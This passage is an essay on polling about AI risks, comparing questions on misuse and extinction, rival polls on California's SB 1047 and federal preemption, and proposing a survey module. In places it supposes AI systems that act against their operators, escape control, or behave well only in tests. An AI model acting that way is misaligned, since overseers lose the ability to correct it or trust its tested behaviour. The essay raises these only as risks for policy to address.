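The term "misuse" is vague. When O'Donovan and colleagues sorted researchers' greatest worries, they kept malicious use separate from misinformation, manipulation, security and fraud, all of which can involve deliberate harm. Malicious use made up 10.6% of answers, and the five categories together made up as much as 23.4%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one. A pollster who wants a single question on misuse has to decide which of these to cover, and may find it easier to list one familiar example or leave the subject out.

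Research on AI misuse is also split among fields. Criminologists study fraud, communication researchers study deepfakes, and security scholars study weapons, often without calling any of it AI misuse. Biały and colleagues' review reflects this split, with deepfakes under generative AI and military systems under security. Reviewers can easily miss such work. Tahaei and colleagues, for example, searched computing conferences and two journals on AI, ethics and society, where a survey of fraud victims would be unlikely to appear.

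At least some of the apparent gap in polling on AI misuse is probably a matter of labels, since pollsters may ask about misuse under other names. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83% about its effects on personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. All three can involve people who do harm on purpose, but the questionnaire doesn't use the word "misuse".

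### Who filled the gap

Sponsors tend to pay for questions that serve their aims, and some have stated those aims. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* describes a 2025 survey of 3,727 British adults, intended to find out how the government could improve attitudes to AI and build "justified trust" so that people would adopt useful applications faster. A sponsor with that aim has little reason to ask about extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory has the opposite interest. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, it wrote "We're not there yet" because it still thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was unlikely.

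Many of the early extinction polls came from organisations that study AI risk or campaign on it, including Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory, the AI Policy Institute and the Campaign for AI Safety. If sponsors' views had distorted the results, one would expect these groups to have found more alarm than universities and commercial pollsters did. The polls of 2023 allow a few comparisons:

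| Subject | Group that studies or campaigns on AI risk | University or commercial pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is likely | Rethink Priorities: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 years | YouGov: 44%, no time limit |
| Concern about extinction from AI | AI Policy Institute: 50% very or extremely | YouGov: 46% very or somewhat |
| Support for a pause, after arguments for and against | Rethink Priorities: 51% | YouGov: 60% |
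| Support for a federal regulator | Rethink Priorities: 70% | Monmouth University Poll: 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good | Rethink Priorities: 31% | Monmouth University Poll: 41% |

Rethink Priorities mostly found less alarm than the others, although more of its respondents wanted a regulator. It also found that 72% of Americans worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives, which weakens the case that the public is frightened. Some of the differences come from wording. Monmouth, for example, described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people picture something more hostile.

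The AI Policy Institute's 50% is close to YouGov's April figure of 46% when the top two answers on each scale are compared, especially as one poll covered registered voters and the other all adults. The 50% looks like an exception next to the 18% or 19% who told YouGov they were "very" concerned because the two scales had different steps.

The most alarming figure as of September 2026, 73%, came from the Quinnipiac University Poll rather than a campaign group, so wording seems to affect the answers more than sponsorship does. Sponsorship could still matter in ways that published results can't reveal, since a campaign group might commission a poll and not publish disappointing results. Sponsors also influence public debate by choosing what to ask about, even when the answers are accurate. Their preferences may change too. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and they found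 that messages about extinction persuade fewer people than messages about jobs, which gives them a reason to ask about jobs.

Critics have also questioned AI Impacts' funding. Scientific American notes that the group has received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that it has little incentive to please anyone because money for this kind of work is easy to find, and that much of the survey's funding goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of rigging, but it doesn't address the possibility that funders who consider extinction important may simply support researchers who already agree with them.

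The influence of industry is harder to assess. Among the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, five acknowledged support from private companies and 15 didn't disclose their funding. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey by Google and Ipsos among those that asked which uses of AI people were excited about or expected to be beneficial. None of the seven works they cite on catastrophic risks comes from an AI company. Companies may well prefer positive topics, but this too is an inference, and the British government asked about benefits in the same year that it asked about bioweapons and loss of control. Without results on extinction from company-funded surveys, there is no way to tell whether company funding changes the answers.

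A funder's interests don't always determine what a study covers, either. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, indirectly funded Biały and colleagues' review. The agency has reason to care about criminals and hostile states using AI, yet the review has no category for misuse.

### What changed in 2023 and 2026

Pollsters have asked about extinction within days of it entering the news. Technology leaders called for a pause in March 2023, and YouGov ran its first poll on extinction on 3 April. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. YouGov asked the British public about extinction two days later, and Public First began its poll for Politico on 13 September.

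This speed makes some explanations less plausible. Few people can have formed a settled view within days, and survey questions had not become cheaper. The danger of suggestion had if anything grown, because respondents had just heard alarming warnings. Pollsters asked anyway, so these were probably not the main obstacles to earlier one-off polls. More likely, editors and sponsors hadn't thought the answers would interest anyone.

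| Explanation | Support for it | Effect of the news |
|---|---|---|
| People have no settled views | Documented as a worry, inferred as a reason for omission | Weakened slightly as more people heard the arguments |
| The scenarios look speculative | Partly documented | Weakened a great deal, since heads of AI companies were giving the warnings |
| Naming extinction suggests it is likely | Inferred for public polls | Did not weaken |
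| Research grew out of acceptance, jobs and applications | Documented | Weakened slowly, as a few academics took up the subject |
| Trackers repeat old questions | Practice documented, effect inferred | Weakened little |
| Space and coding cost money | Documented for open-ended questions | Did not weaken |
| Sponsors choose subjects that serve them | Documented for some sponsors | Weakened, because news organisations wanted the results |
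| Misuse is vague and split between fields | Inferred | Did not weaken |

Pollsters can also take their wording from news events. YouGov's question about a pause mentioned the technology leaders' letter, and Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Misuse has had plenty of news coverage but no equally famous statement for them to quote. This may be one reason the Associated Press-NORC poll of October 2026 covered human control of AI but left misuse off its list of government priorities.

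Slower surveys can't react in the same way. Pew published its results on concern and jobs in August 2026, three weeks before Coxon resigned, so only a later edition can show whether the warnings affected Pew's questions. Academic studies take longer still, and Biały and colleagues describe a gap between developments in AI and research on how the public responds to them.

Some of the increase may also reflect growing interest in AI generally. More than half of the works in Biały and colleagues' review date from 2023 or 2024. If questions about jobs and chatbots increased just as fast, questions about extinction and misuse would still be the same small share of all questions about AI.

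Pollsters who wait for a crisis before asking a question have no earlier results to compare the answers with. YouGov could show in 2026 that liberals had become more worried about AI ending humanity, but only because it had asked them in 2023.

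## What the gap means for policy

Politicians cite polls on AI as a mandate to act, and interest groups commission them to help pass or defeat bills. Few of these polls ask which risk people want reduced, how they want it reduced, or what they would give up for it. So each side of a dispute can usually produce a poll that supports it, as both sides did in California in 2024 and in Washington in 2025.

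### How polls reach lawmakers

In 2024, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan defended legislation against discrimination by AI systems by saying, "This is polling at astronomical rates." KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster that reported the remark, followed it with a Pew finding that 67% of Americans familiar with chatbots worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Pew's question was about regulation in general, so a lawmaker could cite the result equally well for a bill on bioweapons or job losses.

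Interest groups supply many of these figures. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, compiled a memo of polls in which Americans favoured regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute describes its mission in a 2024 press release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, as channelling how Americans feel about AI and pressing lawmakers to act. Its *New Polling* covers 3,969 likely voters in eight states where elections are close, including Maine, North Carolina and Georgia, whom the institute calls "battleground voters".

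Polls can also help officials decide which risks to explain. Dreksler and colleagues point out that some adaptations to AI risks work only if the public understands and supports them. A government that wanted laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would need to explain why, because few people mention AI-designed pathogens unless a pollster brings them up. Asking people how well they understand AI is a poor way to find gaps in their knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that what people think they know about AI doesn't match what they actually know.

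### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for safety and take precautions against catastrophic harm. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) describes it as an attempt to curb malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Polls on the bill were therefore among the few that connected misuse with a specific remedy.

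The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The question included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worry that such laws would hurt small and open-source developers most. Among respondents, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

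In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll with very different results. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents read that the bill would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". They also read that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The question didn't mention safety tests, cyberattacks or weapons, or give any argument for the bill. Only 28% supported the bill, and 46% opposed it. In the previous question, the same respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

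The American Prospect objected that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which excludes nearly all small startups. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that its wording came from the bill and highlighted the financial penalties.

After criticism of its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. The question listed the bill's main requirements, then the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power, and then the supporters' argument about misuse.

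| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision for the Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 | A new agency, fines for startups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball, September 2024 | Safety rules, audits and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

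The last two polls each surveyed about 1,000 likely voters, so chance could explain a difference of about 5 points but not one of 34. The order of the arguments probably mattered little. The July question ended with the opponents' view and the September question with the supporters', yet the results were only three points apart.

The joint poll is the best evidence of the three, but many of the Californians polled had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the 62% mostly reflects their reaction to the poll's description of the bill. That description left out the Chamber's claim that companies would leave the state. When a later question in the same poll raised the danger of stifling innovation and named prominent people and organisations on each side, only 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

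The polls' results on who should regulate AI also seemed to conflict. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought the federal government should handle AI safety and 25% thought the states should. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal rules. A voter who would prefer a federal law but doesn't expect one could have been in the larger group both times.

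Poll sponsors made much more difference here than in the 2023 polls on extinction. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, found 77% support in May, and other polls by the AI Policy Institute found 65% and 70%. Unlike a question about extinction, which can be one sentence long, a question about an unfamiliar bill needs a description, and whoever pays for the poll chooses what goes in it.

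These polls did not decide the bill's fate. In early August, the AI Policy Institute reported that Californians wanted the bill as written and opposed changes Anthropic had proposed. Lawmakers still amended it. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, many of the amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions, and one lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

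### The fight over state AI laws

A similar contest began in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 70% of voters opposed barring state rules "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens". Because the poll statement included this reason, the 70% reflects concern for children as well as opinion on the moratorium.

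On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*). *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) observes that the vote matched the views of most Americans, who want AI regulated, but doesn't claim that public opinion caused it. Senators from both parties also had their own reasons to protect their states' powers.

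In November, Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, and at least three organisations published polls within about a week:

- The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) found that 57% opposed blocking state rules through military spending legislation and 19% supported it.
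- TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, found that 75% wanted a single national policy on AI development. It also found that 68% agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI.
- Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, found that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a ban.

If the same people had answered the first two polls, at least 32% of them (75 + 57 − 100) would have wanted one national policy while opposing the ban. Those answers can be consistent. The Institute for Family Studies asked about adding the provision "to a military spending bill", which some people may dislike whatever the provision says. People can also want a national law and still want their state to act until there is one. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007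 likely voters, offered that answer, and half chose it. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

One question by Demand Progress (2025) shows that including both sides' arguments doesn't guarantee balance. In the question, Democrats argue that Republicans should not attach "unrelated and unpopular provisions" to the defence bill, so respondents were told that the ban was unpopular just before giving their own opinion of it.

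After Congress did not pass the ban, President Trump ordered officials to propose a national framework with few burdens on AI companies (Toscano and Stone, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Among other things, the resulting proposal, outlined in the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, would stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when other people break the law with their models. The first provision would rule out state limits meant to prevent loss of control, and the second would weaken liability for misuse. A person could reasonably support one and oppose the other, but polls asked about "state AI laws" as a whole.

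### What people want done

The polls of September 2026 are strong evidence that most Americans would like AI to advance more slowly, but they give a much less clear picture of how many want it to stop.

| Poll | What respondents could choose | In favour of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
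| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | One of four speeds, including stopping until safety can be evaluated | 30% |

The Future of Life Institute (2025) organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, but its figure is probably higher mainly because respondents weren't offered a milder option. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% chose slowing down. Many of them would presumably accept a pause if the only alternative were to carry on as before. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Someone who saw only the Future of Life Institute's figure could conclude that the public's first choice was a pause, when it seems to be a slowdown.

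The Express Tribune reports that 31% of respondents in the Politico poll favoured continuing to build more advanced systems, so about a fifth chose neither that nor a pause. Landymore reports that 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% and 40%.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on interviews with 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, conducted from 24 to 28 September. In total, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. There is no sign here that the warnings earlier that month made this opinion more common. Blue Rose Research (2026) had found it among 57% of respondents in March, or 67% (57/85) excluding the 15% who said they weren't sure, though the two surveys used different samples.

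In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said human control and the protection of workers were highly important aims for the government. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The low rating for competing with China is notable because President Trump has defended rapid development mainly by pointing to China. The poll doesn't show what people would choose if safety measures put the United States behind, because they rated each aim separately.

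Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Of those surveyed, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. A campaigner could combine the first two groups and say that 77% want American leadership. The California Chamber did this with its own poll, describing 80% as "strong demand" for the state to lead in AI, although that figure included the 38% of respondents who had answered only "somewhat important".

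Support for international measures also depends on how the question is worded. In July, the Program for Public Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland found that 77% favoured working towards a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, including 78% of Republicans, and 79% supported a treaty against weapons that fire without a direct human command. Yet in a May poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI rather than coordinate with other countries. Republicans may support a treaty when asked about it alone but still prefer independent action when they have to choose.

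Most Americans also want the government to do more to regulate AI, but many don't trust either party to handle it well. In March, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% thought neither would do a good job.

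### Which measures fit which risks

Addressing misuse mainly means keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, while addressing loss of control mainly means keeping the systems themselves in check, including before anyone outside the company has used them. Some measures help with both, though not equally.

| Measure | Against malicious use | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
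| Identity checks and limits on access | Keep capable models from some criminals | Help little if a developer's own system escapes control |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Makes it harder to build a pathogen | Blocks one of many ways an AI system could do harm |
| Liability for developers | Gives them a reason to prevent foreseeable crimes | Works for smaller accidents, but nobody could sue after extinction |
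| Testing before release | Can show whether a model helps people make weapons | Can show whether a model disobeys, unless it behaves well only in tests |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Catches abuse on a company's servers, but not on a criminal's own computer | May stop a system before it spreads |
| Limits on development | Delay more capable tools for everyone, including criminals | Delay the systems that would be hardest to control |

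Lawmakers can't tell from general support for regulation which policy to choose. Rutgers University found in August 2026 that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. Some of these respondents may have wanted identity checks for users, and others only rules for AI companies.

Policymakers can also misread answers to more specific questions. In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. An off switch would be useful if people lost control of a system, but it would do little to stop someone from using a chatbot to swindle people. A legislature could cite the 86% to require off switches without addressing the danger that more Americans told Quinnipiac they feared.

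The joint California poll asked directly about the trade-off between keeping capable models from criminals and giving a few companies more power. In the poll, 54% of respondents were more concerned about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31% were more concerned about the concentration of power in big technology companies and closed models. This is a rare and useful result, although respondents had already read about cyberattacks and biological weapons in the first question, which may have influenced their answers.

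Lawmakers also have to settle details that polls never cover. California's next major AI safety bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment exempted risk assessments of models that companies use only internally from public disclosure, and required developers to send confidential summaries to the state instead. That change matters most for loss of control, because a system could escape before its release. A survey question about "regulation" could not have shown whether voters would approve of these amendments.

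### Whether better questions would matter

Support for regulation is high for almost every description of the risk that pollsters use, so it arguably doesn't matter which risk people have in mind. Gallup found that Americans preferred rules for safety and security even if development slowed, with 80% in favour according to Public Citizen's memo. The AI Policy Institute tested whether preferences hold when the wording changes, and reports the same pattern across framings, parties, ages and genders. The existing polls are probably enough for a politician who only wants to know whether voters would tolerate some kind of AI safety law.

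These survey results are not enough for someone who has to write the law. Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 77% depending on the poll, and support for halting development ranged from 30% to nearly two-thirds. The broad majority also includes people who mainly want their jobs protected, and a government could satisfy many of them with a law on layoffs that did nothing about pathogens or rogue agents.

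A more serious doubt is whether voters care enough about AI for better polls to affect policy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters care little about an issue compared with others, elites and institutions largely determine policy. On that view, better polls would only describe opinions that people in power could ignore. The industry also has the money to press its case. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that favours AI, planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm races. An offshoot planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state rules. And Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though every published poll except the Chamber's had found majority support.

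Companies would have little reason to buy advertisements aimed at the public if public opinion had no effect on policy. The moratorium on state AI laws also failed 99 to 1 despite support from parts of the industry. The issue's low salience probably gives lobbyists more influence over details, which few voters follow, than over highly visible votes. Salience can also change quickly, and data centres had already become an issue in major races before the midterms.

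The salience argument is a reason to ask better questions, because many polls ask whether an issue is important in a way that reveals little about its priority. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters considered it essential or important that presidential candidates in 2028 have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would call such a plan unimportant when asked. When The Argument's poll required people to choose two issues, only 6% chose AI.

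Trippenbach and colleagues propose making AI a more salient issue by emphasizing nearer harms, which did better than extinction in their message test. They expect concern about jobs and relationships to create demand for structural measures that would also reduce the larger risks. This might work for measures that serve several purposes, such as independent testing. It is less likely to build support for screening DNA orders, which does not protect jobs. Surveys that asked separately about each risk and remedy could show how far support carries over from one to another.

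The public may also be a poor judge of technical risk. Most people can't evaluate whether a model could help a novice make a virus, and their estimates of extinction risk change enormously with the format of the question. Policymakers shouldn't use such estimates as evidence about the danger. But engineers have no special authority on how much privacy or money to give up for safety, or how much delay to accept, because these aren't technical questions. Ordinary people also have relevant experience of some kinds of misuse, such as fraud.

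Pollsters can partly make up for respondents' lack of knowledge by briefing them first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) explains what AI programs do before asking about rules, and tells respondents that such programs "might unintentionally cause harm or be misused". Answers given after a briefing may differ from what voters will think at an election, but they are a better guide to whether people would accept a policy once it was explained to them, provided that the policy's supporters and critics both find the briefing fair.

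### Standard trackers

In their commentary for the Brookings Institution, Dreksler and colleagues recommend that governments and research institutions fund high-quality, long-running surveys that use the same measures over time and across countries. In their longer report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, they also call for more systematic reviews of survey results and more use of validated questions, which have been tested to check that they measure what they are meant to. They warn that governance that ignores public opinion risks losing legitimacy and effectiveness.

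The Annenberg Public Policy Center has since come closer to this than most. For its two 2026 surveys, it published the answers to repeated questions side by side, with breakdowns by party, age and use of AI. The timing is good because party positions still seem to be forming. Matt Levendusky, a professor who works with the center, called the lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking" and said that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. The lack of polarisation may not last. Rutgers University found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, although overall confidence had barely changed.

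A tracker would be more useful for the disputes described above if it named each risk separately and asked about specific remedies. It should also publish every question in full, along with the questions asked before it. When it covers a pending bill, supporters and opponents could write the description together, as the AI Policy Institute and Ball did. The Chamber of Commerce would have found it harder to dismiss the poll question if it had helped write it.

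### A sample module

The five questions below could go into an existing tracking survey. A random half of the respondents would read about malicious use: "A person or group deliberately uses AI to help make a biological weapon, and releases it." The other half would read about loss of control: "An AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it, and for several weeks nobody is able to stop it." The survey would otherwise be identical for both halves, so any large difference in their answers would come from the risk they read about.

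| Purpose | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | What is the chance that this will happen in the next ten years? | Less than 1 in 1,000; 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100; 1 in 100 to 1 in 10; 1 in 10 to 1 in 2; more than 1 in 2; don't know |
| Severity | If it did happen, what would be the most likely result? | Little lasting harm; thousands of deaths; millions of deaths, but humanity recovers; humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future; don't know |
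| Priority | Divide ten points among these problems to show how much effort the government should put into each. | Both AI events, job losses from AI, healthcare costs, violent crime, natural pandemics |
| Remedy | Which one of these measures would you most want the government to require against this danger? | The six measures in the earlier table, in random order; none; don't know |
| Acceptable cost | Suppose that measure halved the chance of this happening but cost your household [$20, $100 or $500] a year. Would you support or oppose it? | Support; oppose; don't know |

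The likelihood scale goes below 1% because many people otherwise treat 1% as the smallest possible answer. Existential risk appears under severity as a possible outcome of either event, and it includes futures in which people survive but are not in control. A pollster could therefore report how many people both think there is at least a 1 in 100 chance of losing control of an AI system and expect that to end humanity's future, which no existing poll can show.

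Both halves choose from the same six measures in the remedy question. If most people choose identity checks against misuse and limits on development against loss of control, they distinguish between the risks and probably want separate laws. If most choose testing for both risks, one law might satisfy them.

Each respondent would see only one of the three costs, chosen at random. The invented figures below show how support might come out. They count people who wanted no measure as opposed.

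| Risk | $20 a year | $100 a year | $500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 72% | 55% | 30% |
| Loss of control | 75% | 66% | 53% |

Majority support for the misuse measures would end somewhere between $100 and $500. If it fell evenly between those amounts, it would reach 50% at

100 + (55 − 50) / (55 − 30) × 400 = $180

Support for measures against loss of control would still be above 50% at a cost of $500. An ordinary question about whether people favour regulation might have shown about 75% in favour for each risk, and so no difference between them.

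A survey of 4,000 people would put about 667 in each cell of that table, giving a margin of error of 3.8 points for each cell and 5.4 points for the difference between two cells. The 53% in the example would therefore not be statistically distinguishable from 50%. People also tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical, so the comparison between risks would be more reliable than the dollar amounts. Later editions could ask whether people would accept an identity check or a two-year wait for new medicines, instead of asking about money.
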